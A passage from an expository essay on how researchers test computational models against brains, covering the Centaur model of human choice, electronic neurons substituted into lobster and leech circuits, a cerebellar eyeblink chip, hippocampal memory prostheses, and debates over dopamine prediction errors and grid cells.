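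A control experiment by Da Pelo and colleagues weakens this comparison. When they removed information about the current trial's reward, one model's score rose to 0.67 and another's to 0.69, which is no better than guessing. The close match depended on information that a player doesn't have when choosing. The researchers acknowledge that the models were sensitive to what they were given, and that the two ways of estimating probabilities aren't strictly comparable. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary language models predict people as well as Centaur does.

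Their argument about mechanism doesn't depend on that result. They list four features that psychologists attribute to people playing this game: learning from each outcome, planning with knowledge of where the rockets go, holding information in memory, and having a limited memory. They judge that Centaur has only the third. Their claim that it doesn't learn is debatable, because although its parameters stay fixed during a game, each outcome is added to its input text and can change its later predictions.

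Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's uncertainty predicted how long people took to answer, although the model was trained only on choices. It accounted for 87 per cent of the variance, compared with 77 per cent for the specialised models. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that any model with accurate choice probabilities will also predict response times, because people take longer when a choice is uncertain. Pylyshyn's objection to a model that prints a time beside each answer applies here too.

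The 2025 paper claims less than strong equivalence. It presents Centaur as a step towards a theory of cognition, and gives an example of how it could help researchers find one. In the example, people had chosen between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people count the favourable ratings and follow the most reliable expert when there is a tie. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formal rule and looked for choices that Centaur predicted but the rule did not. In those cases, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule that combined the two considerations fitted the data as well as Centaur did, and is easy to understand. Centaur helped by showing which choices were predictable, and it could have done so whatever its inner workings.

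Limited memory allows a more direct test of those workings. When people have to remember something else while playing the spaceship game, they plan less and repeat rewarded choices more. Centaur can refer back to the whole text of the game, so its design gives no reason to expect extra material to reduce its planning. Researchers could add a memory task that appears in none of the training experiments, state in advance how much planning should decline, and compare Centaur's simulated players with new human players.

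## Putting the artificial part into the living circuit

Researchers can only compare Centaur's choices with people's, because they can't put it inside a person's brain. But some candidates are small enough, and some living circuits are mapped well enough, for a *substitution test*. The experimenter removes or silences the target, connects the candidate to the target's inputs and outputs, and checks whether the function returns.

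This can be harder to pass than a comparison of recordings. The rest of the nervous system reacts to whatever the candidate does, and those reactions become the candidate's next inputs. A small timing error can therefore grow from one cycle to the next. (It can also shrink if the living neighbours correct it, which makes a poor candidate look better than it is.)

### Controls

Suppose a rat does a task correctly 85 per cent of the time. Silencing a circuit lowers this to 55 per cent, and an implanted device brings it back to 80. The device may be doing the circuit's job, but perhaps the drug that silenced the circuit wore off, or perhaps any electrical stimulation would have helped. Two further conditions separate these explanations:

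| Condition | Device does the job | Circuit has recovered | Any stimulation helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device connected | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Device disconnected | 55% | 80% | 55% |
| Device gives scrambled output | 55% | 80% | 80% |

Scrambled output has the same number and strength of pulses as the real output, but they arrive at the wrong times or places. The experimenter should randomize the order of the conditions, so that a drug wearing off affects all of them equally, and should check directly that the living part stays inactive. If the function is a kind of learning, the test also needs a session in which the stimuli arrive at unrelated times. A device that learns links between stimuli should learn nothing in that session.

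Even with every control in place, a successful replacement is weak evidence about how the device works. Either of the two adding machines could replace the other in a shop till, even though they work differently.

### Electronic neurons in a lobster

The first candidates for replacement were single neurons in the circuit that produces the pyloric rhythm of crabs and lobsters. Researchers can recognise each type of cell in this circuit and know how the cells connect. The AB neuron and two PD neurons set the pace. The LP neuron and the PD neurons inhibit each other, so the LP neuron fires in alternation with the PD neurons.

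In *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons* (1992), Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues extended the dynamic clamp from a synapse to a whole cell. They built a computer model of an LP neuron from measurements in a crab and connected it to a living PD neuron in a spiny lobster. The computer updated the model every 0.7 milliseconds.

The researchers adjusted the model until it fired at the same point in the cycle as the lobster's own LP neuron, so the match in timing was the result of fitting. The LP neuron was still in place, so the experiment added a cell without replacing one. They learned more by increasing the model's H current, which changed one current in one cell more precisely than any drug could have. The model then fired more spikes in each burst, which delayed the next burst in the living PD neuron and lengthened the whole cycle.

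Later experiments did replace cells. According to Pinto, Varona and colleagues (2000), in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, the Le Masson group replaced an LP, PD or PY neuron (PY is another cell type in the circuit) with a more detailed model and found that many aspects of the rhythm survived. The group also used hybrids to study other circuits. In one study, described in *Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering*, the group connected living cells from the thalamus to model neurons and showed that inhibitory feedback can cut the cortex off from sensory signals, much as in sleep.

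Szücs and colleagues reported the best-known replacement in 2000. In *Physics and Medicine*, team members Abarbanel and Selverston (2000) explain that they deliberately damaged a neuron in the lobster's circuit, and the remaining cells then fired too irregularly to control the muscles. When they connected an electronic neuron in its place, the normal rhythm returned. The irregular firing without the device served as the disconnected control.

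The team's university, UCSD (1999), announced that the circuit cost $7.50 in parts and returned "the entire network" of 14 neurons to normal. It also said this was the first time artificial and biological neurons had worked together in a network, although Renaud-LeMasson and colleagues had connected them seven years earlier. Pinto and colleagues, who included most of the same researchers, describe the experiment more narrowly. The electronic neuron replaced the AB neuron in its interaction with an isolated pair of PD neurons, so the restored group had three neurons.

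### How much of a neuron the electronic one copied

The electronic neuron in that experiment had three variables. Pinto and colleagues then built a version with four:

$$\begin{aligned}
\dot x &= ay + bx^2 - cx^3 - dz + I\\
\dot y &= e - fx^2 - y - gw\\
\dot z &= \mu\left(-z + S(x + h)\right)\\
\dot w &= \nu\left(-kw + r(y + l)\right)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $x$ is the voltage, $y$ a fast current and $z$ a slow one. The even slower $w$ represents a process such as the movement of calcium in and out of stores inside the cell. The other letters are constants, apart from the input current $I$. Disconnecting one wire sets $g$ to zero and gives the three-variable version. No term corresponds to a particular ion channel, so by Kaplan and Craver's standard the equations map only weakly, at best, onto the neuron's mechanism. Rob Elson, who worked on the project, said they had managed to replace the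 neuron without worrying about "all the small cogs working behind the scenes".

A neuron of this design fires irregularly on its own, as an isolated lobster neuron does, and the regular rhythm appears only when the cells interact, so the device was not simply acting as a metronome. When Pinto and colleagues strengthened the electrical connection between two electronic neurons, the bursts first synchronised and then became regular.

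If irregular oscillators built quite differently can steady one another, many devices might have restored the lobster's rhythm. A useful further control would be an oscillator with roughly the right frequency but deliberately wrong equations. If it also restored the rhythm, the experiment would be weak evidence for the particular model.

Pinto and colleagues also coupled their four-variable neuron to a living PD neuron, without removing any cell. With a positive electrical connection, the two neurons burst together, though their individual spikes did not line up. With a negative connection, which doesn't occur in nature, they took turns bursting. Pairs of living neurons and pairs of electronic ones behave the same way.

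Aliaga, Busca and colleagues (2003), in *Electronic neuron within a ganglion of a leech (Hirudo medicinalis)*, compared a cell with its replacement more directly. A leech's P cells respond to pressure on the skin and excite another neuron, called AP. In ten experiments, they stimulated first a P cell and then their device, and recorded the same AP neuron each time. They adjusted how fast the device's artificial transmitter faded and how strongly it acted, until the AP neuron fired the same number of spikes at the same times as it had for the P cell.

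That match was also the result of fitting. But when the researchers changed the AP neuron's resting voltage, its responses to the cell and to the device changed in similar ways, which is closer to a held-out test. The experiment covers only the P cell's output, because an electrical stimulator triggered the device, which cannot sense pressure.

A mammalian example shows why the living part has to be inactive. *Generation of Locomotor-Like Activity in the Isolated Rat Spinal Cord* (2016) describes an artificial rhythm generator that stimulated two sites in a newborn rat's spinal cord and produced sustained alternation between left and right. But an isolated newborn cord can produce a walking rhythm by itself, so the stimulation may have either supplied the rhythm or activated a living generator that did.

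### A chip that learned when to blink

The lobster's electronic neuron had a fixed job, but Hogri, Bamford and colleagues (2015), in *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis*, tried to replace a circuit that learns. If an animal repeatedly hears a sound just before a puff of air hits its eye, it gradually learns to blink in time for the puff. Damage to a small part of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, permanently prevents the animal from learning this response and erases the response if the animal has already learned it.

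The chip follows a widely used account of how the cerebellum does it:

1. Signals about the sound arrive through the pontine nuclei and signals about the puff through the inferior olive. Both reach the Purkinje cells.
2. Purkinje cells normally hold back the deep nuclei, which can trigger a blink.
3. When both signals arrive together, the synapse that carries the sound signal weakens. After many trials the sound makes the Purkinje cells pause, which frees the deep nuclei to trigger a blink.
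4. The deep nuclei also inhibit the olive. Once the blink comes early enough, this feedback blocks the puff signal and the synapse strengthens slightly. The timing of the blink therefore settles around a useful value.

The chip reduces all this to one synapse with weight $w$, which changes after each trial:

$$\Delta w = \begin{cases} -\delta_d & \text{if the chip detects the sound and the puff}\\ +\delta_p & \text{if it detects only the sound}\\ 0 & \text{if it detects only the puff}\end{cases}$$

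Each detected sound starts a declining trace that represents Purkinje activity. The trace's starting height depends on $w$. When the trace falls below a threshold, the chip stimulates the nerve cells that close the eyelid. Weakening the synapse makes the trace start lower and cross the threshold sooner, so the blink comes earlier.

Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues (2014), in *A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System*, give numbers for a closely related model. The trace falls from $w$ to $0.5w$ over 350 milliseconds, and the threshold is 0.2. If the fall is a straight line, the blink signal comes after

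$$t = 700\left(1 - \frac{0.2}{w}\right) \text{ milliseconds}.$$

At the starting weight of 0.5, the trace never falls below 0.25 and there is no blink. At a weight of 0.4, the signal comes at 350 milliseconds, just as the trace ends. At a weight of 0.25, it comes after 140 milliseconds.

### Three rats

Hogri and colleagues connected the chip to three deeply anaesthetised rats. A burst of noise lasted 400 milliseconds, and the puff began 300 milliseconds after the noise started. Electrodes recorded the sound signal from the pontine nuclei and the puff signal from the olive, except in rat 15, where the puff signal was clearer at an earlier relay. After the paired trials, the researchers began a second phase, called *extinction*, in which they played the sound without the puff. This makes a normal animal stop blinking in response to the sound.

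| | Rat 15 | Rat 20 | Rat 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds detected | 71% | 40% | 55% |
| Puffs detected | 93% | 29% | 43% |
| Paired trials | 145 | 145 | 60 |
| First blink | Trial 53 | Trial 56 | Trial 17 |
| Response rate, last third of paired trials | 45.2% | 22.5% | 50% |
| Average start of blink after sound, last third | 313 ms | 342 ms | 169 ms |
| Sound-alone trials | 73 | 156 | 123 |
| Extinction | Last blink on 5th trial | Last blink on 17th trial | 10% response rate in last third |

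All three hybrids acquired the blink, and two lost it completely. The response rates look low, but living rats also level off well below 100 per cent, and the chip couldn't respond to a sound it failed to detect.

The timing is less impressive. A normal rat starts to blink 100 to 200 milliseconds before the puff, so that its eye is most fully closed when the air arrives. In rats 15 and 20, the average blink began 13 and 42 milliseconds after the puff had started. Rat 21 blinked 131 milliseconds before the puff, which is within the normal range, but this was because the chip registered almost one false puff per second, which weakened the synapse too much.

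The same fault explains why extinction failed. If false puffs arrive at random at that rate, at least one falls within a 400-millisecond sound on about a third of trials. The chip then treats a sound-alone trial as a paired one. After 81 extinction trials, the synapse in rat 21 began to weaken again.

### What the designers supplied

Hogri and colleagues chose the speed of learning in advance, so it was not a result of the experiment. They recorded each rat's responses before training and set $\delta_d$ and $\delta_p$ so that the blinks would reach a delay of about 300 milliseconds within 60 trials. Rats normally need 300 to 500 trials.

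The sizes of the two steps also have to suit the quality of the recordings. If the chip detected the two stimuli independently in rat 20, it detected both on about 12 per cent of paired trials and only the sound on about 28 per cent. Ignoring false detections, the weight falls on average only if $\delta_d$ is more than about 2.4 times $\delta_p$. With equal steps, the synapse would have strengthened during training and the rat would never have blinked.

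The designers also fixed how fast and how far the eyelid closed. A living cerebellum controls both, while the chip could control only whether and when it sent a standard train of pulses.

The chip has no deep nuclei and no connection that inhibits the olive, so it lacks the biological feedback in step 4. But its stimulation happened to cause electrical interference that hid the puff signal for 150 milliseconds after each blink began, and Hogri and colleagues used this interference instead.

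It also explains the late blinks. In a living animal, the feedback takes tens of milliseconds to reach the olive, so a blink that starts only just before the puff comes too late to block the puff signal. The synapse therefore keeps weakening and the blink moves earlier. The interference has no such delay, so as soon as the blink begins just before the puff signal, the signal disappears and the blink stops moving earlier.

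Removing the interference without adding a feedback path would probably have made the system worse, because nothing would then have stopped the synapse from weakening. The candidate that passed the test was therefore the chip together with its interference, and a description of only the circuit on the chip would leave out a working part.

The anaesthetised rats never blinked unless the device stimulated them, even when the puff hit the eye, which showed that the living circuit was out of action. Hogri and colleagues also checked whether the chip's detection of the stimuli changed systematically during training, which might have meant that the brain was learning too, and found that it didn't. The device therefore produced the blinks. But the task is easier in anaesthetised rats, because awake ones move, blink by themselves and produce noisier signals. Hogri and colleagues say that the next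 step should be to test the device in awake animals with damaged cerebellums, and that their results don't prove that the model works the way the cerebellum does.

### A control for false learning

Herreros and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the three-rat study, had tested a fuller version of the model on one anaesthetised rat. This version included the feedback path, with a delay of about 100 milliseconds. The rat received 190 trials with the sound and the puff, then 180 with the sound alone. The first blink came on trial 29, but the first well-timed blink, meaning one that began at least 20 milliseconds before the puff, came on trial 118. Well-timed blinks led the puff by 50 milliseconds on average. They stopped within 30 trials of the sound alone, while late blinks took about 100 trials to disappear.

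Interference spoiled this experiment in a different way. The equipment blocked the olive signal for two seconds after every blink, so the model's delayed feedback had no signal left to block. Herreros and colleagues think some of the well-timed blinks resulted partly from noisy signals.

They found a more worrying problem in the olive, whose background activity rose during training and fell during extinction. The model responds to a background pulse as it does to a puff, so the rise could have weakened the synapse and the fall could have restored it, even if the model had learned nothing about the link between sound and puff.

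To test whether the pairing of sound and puff mattered, Herreros and colleagues shuffled the timing of the recorded olive signals within each trial and ran the model 20,000 times. The synapse still weakened, and the model produced a few blinks. The real session produced clearly more, so the pairing mattered, but part of what looked like learning may have been drift. The researchers then had the model re-estimate the background activity every 150 seconds. In simulations this removed the false learning, but it also reduced the number of correct blinks when the stimuli were paired.

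Hogri and colleagues report no session with unpaired stimuli. Extinction is a partial substitute, because the blinks in two rats stopped once the puffs stopped. But in the earlier experiment a fall in background activity could have produced the same result, so a session with unpaired stimuli would have been better evidence.

### A fitted model of the hippocampus

Theodore Berger, Robert Hampson, Sam Deadwyler, Dong Song and their colleagues developed a device that predicts the output of one part of the hippocampus, CA1, from activity in another part, CA3, which sends signals to it. They did not try to copy the hippocampal circuit. According to *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* (2014), the aim is to restore the output signals of a damaged region so that the next region still receives them.

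In outline, the model gives each CA1 cell $j$ a running total

$$u_j(t) = k_0 + \sum_i \sum_{\tau} k_{ij}(\tau)\,x_i(t-\tau) + \sum_i \sum_{\tau_1,\tau_2} k_{ij}(\tau_1,\tau_2)\,x_i(t-\tau_1)\,x_i(t-\tau_2) + \dots$$

where $x_i$ is 1 when CA3 cell $i$ fires and 0 otherwise. The first sum adds up the effects of single spikes, depending on how long ago they happened. The second allows two spikes close together to have more or less effect than they would separately. The model also includes random noise and the after-effect of the cell's own spikes, and it predicts a spike when the total crosses a threshold. The researchers estimate all the $k$ values from recordings of a working hippocampus. The values summarise what CA3 activity leads to in CA1 and need not correspond to particular synapses.

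*Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* (Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues, 2013) describes the test. A rat presses whichever of two levers appears, waits, sometimes for 30 seconds or more, and then must choose the other lever. When the model detects the right activity in CA3, it stimulates CA1 within about 50 milliseconds, using the pattern that normally accompanies a correct choice.

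Stimulating at the moment of the first lever press improved the rats' choices. The same pattern delivered three seconds late had no effect. Stimulation from a model with scrambled coefficients didn't help either and sometimes made performance worse. These controls, which the eyeblink experiments lacked, make it unlikely that just any stimulation would have worked.

Repeated stimulation complicated the comparison between trials with the device on and off. Over 15 sessions, rats that received stimulation also improved on trials without it, compared with rats that had never been stimulated. The stimulation seems to have caused lasting changes in the brain or the rats' habits, which is good for a treatment but isn't what one expects from a part that only replaces another.

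Most of these rats also had a working hippocampus, so the device was helping the target rather than replacing it. The closest thing to a substitution test came in 2011, when Berger and colleagues used a drug to disrupt the connection from CA3 to CA1 and bridged it with the device. *Memory Prosthesis*, a 2019 review, reports over 90 per cent success with the device and under 50 per cent without it. Those figures need caution, because guessing between two levers gives 50 per cent, so a score below that would be worse than chance. Deadwyler and colleagues also show that accuracy falls steadily as the wait gets longer, so a single percentage means little without the length of the wait.

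In the 2013 experiment, researchers sent patterns from a trained rat to the hippocampus of a second rat that had never had to wait during the task, and the second rat did better. This is hard to reconcile with a precise code in individual cells, because electrodes in two rats never sit beside matching cells. Perhaps a coarser pattern is enough. The methods describe a comparison only with trials without stimulation, which can't show whether the improvement came from the content of the pattern or just from stimulation at the right time.

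Hogri and colleagues liken the two approaches to two kinds of amnesia, because a fitted model can reproduce what the animal has already learned but can't learn anything new, while their chip can learn but starts with no memories. Fitting a model also requires recordings from the healthy circuit, and few patients will have had electrodes in their hippocampus before illness damaged it.

### The device in people

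Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) announced the first human results. In a pilot study, stimulation based on each patient's own hippocampal activity improved short-term memory by 35 to 37 per cent over baseline. The device reads from the hippocampus and stimulates it, so it was assisting living tissue. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory*, a 2022 study of patients with a history of head impact or brain injury, sets a higher standard for a true prosthesis, which would have to replace the hippocampus's output.

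Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, moved further from substitution by using fixed patterns, each meant for a particular kind of content. They derived the patterns from the patient's own activity. But even if a fixed pattern improves memory, it doesn't do the job the original model was built for, which was to convert CA3 signals into CA1 signals as they arrive.

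The evidence in people was still thin in 2026. In *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) count eight patients who had received the model-driven stimulation, though this figure seems to leave out the later studies. They say that nobody has established how widely the benefit applies, and they warn against mixing these results with those of ordinary deep brain stimulation, which shifts the activity of a whole network without supplying particular signals. Another 2026 review, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, calls current memory prostheses "still largely exploratory".

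### Replacing every neuron

In 1999 UCSD said the next step in the lobster work was to replace the remaining neurons one by one with electronic ones. Philosophers had already imagined doing this to a person. In 1980 Pylyshyn described a brain in which chips gradually replace the cells, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaces. The person would go on talking as before. Pylyshyn was replying to the philosopher John Searle, who held that a mind depends on the particular causal powers of a brain. As an objection, Pylyshyn suggested that if Searle was right, the person's words would at some point stop meaning anything to them, and nobody else would notice.

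The story assumes that if each replacement works, all of them together will. There are two reasons to doubt this in the lobster. Suppose each electronic neuron lengthens the rhythm by 2 per cent, and the muscles tolerate a change of 5 per cent. Each replacement would pass if tested alone, but 14 of them would compound to 32 per cent. The electronic neurons also have no receptors for dopamine or serotonin. If only one neuron is electronic, the 13 living ones can still respond to these chemicals and may make the electronic one follow, but if all 14 are electronic, none can respond.

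Cao thinks even the first neuron would be hard to replace with a chip. To have the same inputs and outputs as the neuron, the chip must handle chemical signals as well as electrical ones. A neuron's inputs also change how it responds later, so the chip would have to change in the same ways. A device that did all this might have to absorb and release the same molecules at the same times, and would end up being made of much the same materials as a neuron. On this view, it may be impossible to build a chip with the same causal role as a neuron.

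The obvious reply is that a replacement needs only the details that matter for the function. Neurons warm their surroundings slightly, but few people would insist that a chip give off the same heat. The experiments support this for narrow functions. Three variables were enough to restore a rhythm among three lobster cells, and one artificial synapse roughly did a job that may involve more than a million real ones. Cao, whose doubts are mainly about whole brains, could accept these results.

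But someone has to decide which details matter, and the answer depends on the function and the conditions. Even heat can matter, since warming stopped most of Morozova and colleagues' release circuits. Researchers can list the relevant details for a lobster's stomach rhythm and test that list, but nobody has such a list for everything a person can do, so the reply can't yet show that a chip would be enough. Cao's argument doesn't show that a chip wouldn't be enough either, because many of the chemical details may be side effects.

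### Whether experience would survive

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that if the replacement worked, the person's conscious experience would survive too. If it didn't survive, it would have to either vanish suddenly or fade. A sudden loss would mean that a single chip had ended all of the person's experience, which seems arbitrary. If experience faded, at some stage the person would see only a faint pink while sincerely insisting that they saw bright red. They would be reasoning perfectly well, yet be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers found this so implausible that he concluded experience would almost certainly stay the same.

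In 1992 Searle took the other possibility seriously and imagined a patient who is going blind as the chips go in but hears their own voice report that they can see perfectly well. Chalmers's argument counters this, because the patient's alarm would need some brain process to carry it, and by assumption the chips leave every such process unchanged.

A substitution test can't show whether the patient's experience survives the replacement. A successful replacement produces the same reports as before, so a patient who had kept their experience and a patient who had lost it would say the same things. Stopping halfway and asking doesn't help, because the remaining living cells receive the same signals as before, so the patient's answers wouldn't change. Chalmers's conclusion depends on the premise that a rational person could not be so wrong about their own experience. That premise may well be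 true, but the patient's reports can't test it.

Function can return without experience. Hogri and colleagues' rats were under deep anaesthesia when the chip gave them a learned blink, so they presumably felt neither the puff nor the blink.

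## Two claims followed from resemblance to test: dopamine and grid cells

Researchers have compared dopamine neurons and grid cells with machine-learning systems using most kinds of test, and have argued about the results for years. But nobody has replaced either kind of cell in an animal with an artificial part.

### An error signal in the midbrain

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send the chemical dopamine to many other parts of the brain. The claim is that brief changes in their firing carry the error term of *temporal-difference learning*, an algorithm for predicting rewards that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s. The algorithm gives each situation $s$ a value $V(s)$, the reward it expects from then on. When the learner moves from $s$ to a new situation $s'$ and receives a reward $r$, the error is

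$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

and the learner changes $V(s)$ by $\alpha\delta$. Here $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning.

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. Let $\gamma$ be 1 and $\alpha$ be 0.5, and let the value of waiting for the light stay at 0.

| Trial | Value of the light beforehand | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
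|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After many, but no juice | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported the match in 1997, in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*. A monkey's dopamine neurons fired a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. After the monkey learned that a cue predicted juice, the burst came at the cue and the juice had little effect. If the juice failed to come, firing dropped below its usual rate at about the time the juice was due.

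The drop is the most informative part, because a neuron that signalled reward should not have fallen below its usual rate, and one that signalled surprise should have fired more. Most of the recordings were older than the model, so the match was not predicted in advance. But Sutton and Barto had not designed the algorithm to fit dopamine neurons, which makes the match more impressive than a fitted curve would be.

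The algorithm also predicts that if there are several steps between the light and the juice, the error should move back through them one at a time as the animal learns. This prediction took much longer to confirm. Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported a gradual shift of this kind in mice in 2022.

### Blocking, and a burst on demand

A cue can come before juice many times without the animal learning anything from it. Pascale Waelti, Anthony Dickinson and Schultz used this effect, known as *blocking*, in 2001 to separate the effect of prediction errors from that of mere pairing. They first taught monkeys that picture A led to juice and picture B did not. They then showed A together with a new picture X, and B together with a new picture Y, and gave juice after both pairs.

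X and Y now had the same history of pairing with juice. But A already predicted the juice, so the error after A and X was $1 - 1 = 0$ and X should have gained no value. After B and Y the error was $1 - 0 = 1$, so Y should have gained value. When the monkeys later saw X and Y alone, they licked in anticipation mainly for Y, and their dopamine neurons responded mainly to Y. Psychologists had known about blocking in behaviour since the 1960s, but the neurons' response was a new finding and could easily have been different.

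In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested this by intervention. They made rats' dopamine neurons sensitive to light, so that light from an optical fibre could trigger a burst. The rats went through a blocking procedure with sugar water as the reward, and the experimenters triggered a burst just as the fully predicted reward arrived. If dopamine carries $\delta$, the burst should create an error where there would have been none, and the new cue should gain value. As predicted, these rats later responded more to the new cue than rats that had received the same stimulation at other times. Triggering a burst when an expected reward failed to arrive also slowed the rats' loss of interest in the cue.

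This shows that dopamine activity at the right moment can cause learning, which no recording could show, but it doesn't show that the neurons normally calculate $\delta$. The burst may have acted as an extra reward, for example, and the equation gives the same result whether the experimenter adds 0.5 to $r$ or to $\delta$.

### Many errors instead of one

Machine learning then supplied a more detailed prediction. Will Dabney and colleagues took it in 2020 from *distributional reinforcement learning*, a method for artificial agents in which many predictors together learn the range of possible rewards and not only the average. In their version for the brain, each dopamine cell has its own learning rate for good surprises, $\alpha^+$, and for bad ones, $\alpha^-$. If a drop of juice is worth 1 or 9 with equal probability, a cell's prediction $V$ settles where the two pulls balance:

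$$\alpha^+(9 - V) = \alpha^-(V - 1).$$

A cell that learns equally fast from good and bad surprises settles at $V = 5$. One that learns three times as fast from good surprises settles at 7, and one that learns three times as fast from bad surprises settles at 3. A drop worth 4 should therefore excite the cell that settles at 3 and inhibit the other two.

Dabney and colleagues looked for this in existing recordings from mice that had received liquid in seven different amounts, chosen at random. Different cells did switch from inhibition to excitation at different amounts. The cells that switched at larger amounts also tended to react more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, as the theory requires. Cells could differ in their switching points for many reasons, so the link between switching points and reactions to surprise is better evidence than the differences in switching points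 alone.

### Looking back from the reward

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine had only looked like a prediction error. In their model, known as ANCCR, an animal that receives a reward looks back for what came before it. Suppose a light comes on 20 times and juice follows 10 times, never without the light. Looking back from the juice, the light was there 100 per cent of the time. The animal can turn this into a forecast by allowing for how common each event is:

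$$P(\text{juice} \mid \text{light}) = P(\text{light} \mid \text{juice}) \times \frac{\text{number of juice drops}}{\text{number of lights}} = 1 \times \frac{10}{20} = 0.5.$$

According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*'s summary of this account, dopamine conveys a causal association, and the animal remembers possible causes for longer when rewards are further apart.

Both accounts predict that the dopamine response will move from the juice to the light, and both allow an artificial burst to cause learning. Jeong and colleagues looked for cases where the two accounts differ. In one test, they gave mice that had never done a task drops of sugar water at random times, without any cue. Under the error account, the response to a drop should start high and then stay level or fall as the mice come to expect rewards in that place, but it grew. A defender of that account could reply that the mice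 first had to learn that the sound or feel of a drop meant sugar, but this adds an assumption to the theory after the result.

The best-known reply came from Lechen Qian and colleagues in 2025. Their mice learned that a cue led to a reward, then began to receive extra rewards, either without warning or after a second cue. The first cue came before the same share of rewards in both groups, so a simple retrospective account predicts that both would lose the same amount of interest in it. Under the error account, unannounced rewards raise the value of waiting. If that value rises from 0 to 0.3, the error when the first cue appears drops from 1 to 0.7. Announced rewards instead raise the value of the second cue and barely change the value of waiting. Qian and colleagues found that unannounced rewards weakened the first cue more than announced rewards did, as the error account predicts.

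*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, written in defence of ANCCR, calls the design elegant but the conclusion premature. Two cues that lead to the same reward may become partly interchangeable to the animal. If so, every announced reward still follows something like the first cue, which protects that cue. This is possible, and researchers could test it by making the two cues or their rewards very different, which should weaken the protection.

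*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, a later paper from the retrospective side, reports that mice learn from each reward in proportion to the time between rewards. When rewards are ten times further apart, mice learn ten times as much from each pairing, so they learn as much from 6 pairings in an hour as from 60. Temporal-difference learning with a fixed $\alpha$ predicts far more learning from 60. But an $\alpha$ that grew with the interval would reproduce the result, so the finding refutes the usual learning rule without ruling out that dopamine carries an error. The finding still gives ANCCR an advantage, because ANCCR already explains the effect, while temporal-difference learning would need an added explanation for why $\alpha$ grows.

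Timing also affects dopamine in other ways. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025), Floeder, Jeong and colleagues found that the slow climb in dopamine that sometimes precedes a reward appears only when the gaps between trials are short. In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (2024), Balsam, Simpson and colleagues propose a third account, in which learning depends on how much information a cue gives the animal about when the reward will come.

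Newer evidence also supports the error account, though the errors are of a more complicated kind. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (Qü, Tai and colleagues, 2025), mice chose between two options whose payoffs switched without warning. Models in which the mouse infers the currently better option fitted the dopamine signal more closely than models without such beliefs. The result also shows how flexible the error account is, because nobody can observe what a mouse counts as a "situation", and a different choice of $s$ gives different values and errors. A defender can often rescue the equation by changing the list of situations, so a good test has to specify the list in advance.

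The dispute was still open in 2026. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* rightly says that a large body of evidence from recordings and optogenetic experiments supports the error hypothesis. But much of that evidence supports the broader claim that dopamine helps animals learn about rewards. Temporal-difference error still describes the signal well in many simple tasks, but it is much less certain that the neurons compute it.

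### Grid cells and keeping track of position

A grid cell fires whenever an animal reaches any of many spots that form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Researchers first described these cells in 2005, in the rat's medial entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. The cells belong to a handful of groups called *modules*. Within a module, the lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift.

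The usual explanation is that grid cells support *path integration*, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why modules would suit this job. In a simplified version on a straight track, one module repeats every 3 steps and another repeats every 4, so seven cells can distinguish 12 positions. At position 7, the active cells are number 1 in the first module and number 3 in the second (counting from 0). One step forward moves each module on by one, to cells 2 and 0, which is the code for position 8. The same rule works everywhere on the track. *Place cells*, hippocampal cells that typically fire in one or a few spots, would follow an equally simple rule if each fired in only one spot, but it would take 12 of them to distinguish 12 positions.

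Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a network to do path integration in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide. The network received the speed and direction of a simulated rat and learned to output the activity of artificial place cells and head-direction cells. After 15 seconds, its position estimate was off by 16 centimetres on average, compared with 91 centimetres before training. In one layer, 129 of the 512 units had a significantly grid-like pattern. The spacings of these patterns fell into three clusters, each about 1.5 times the next smallest, much as in rodents. Retraining the network 100 times produced about the same share of grid-like units each time.

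They also reported that no grids appeared without regularisation, such as *dropout*, which silenced half of that layer at random at every step. They likened this to noise in the brain, and concluded that grid-like units emerge in "a generic network trained to path integrate".

In 2019, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues offered an explanation in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, along with cleaner grids from a simpler network. They had doubts about the earlier result because smoothed random noise looked about as grid-like as Banino's units. A longer version, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, lists as its first highlight that networks "trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells".

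### Eleven thousand networks

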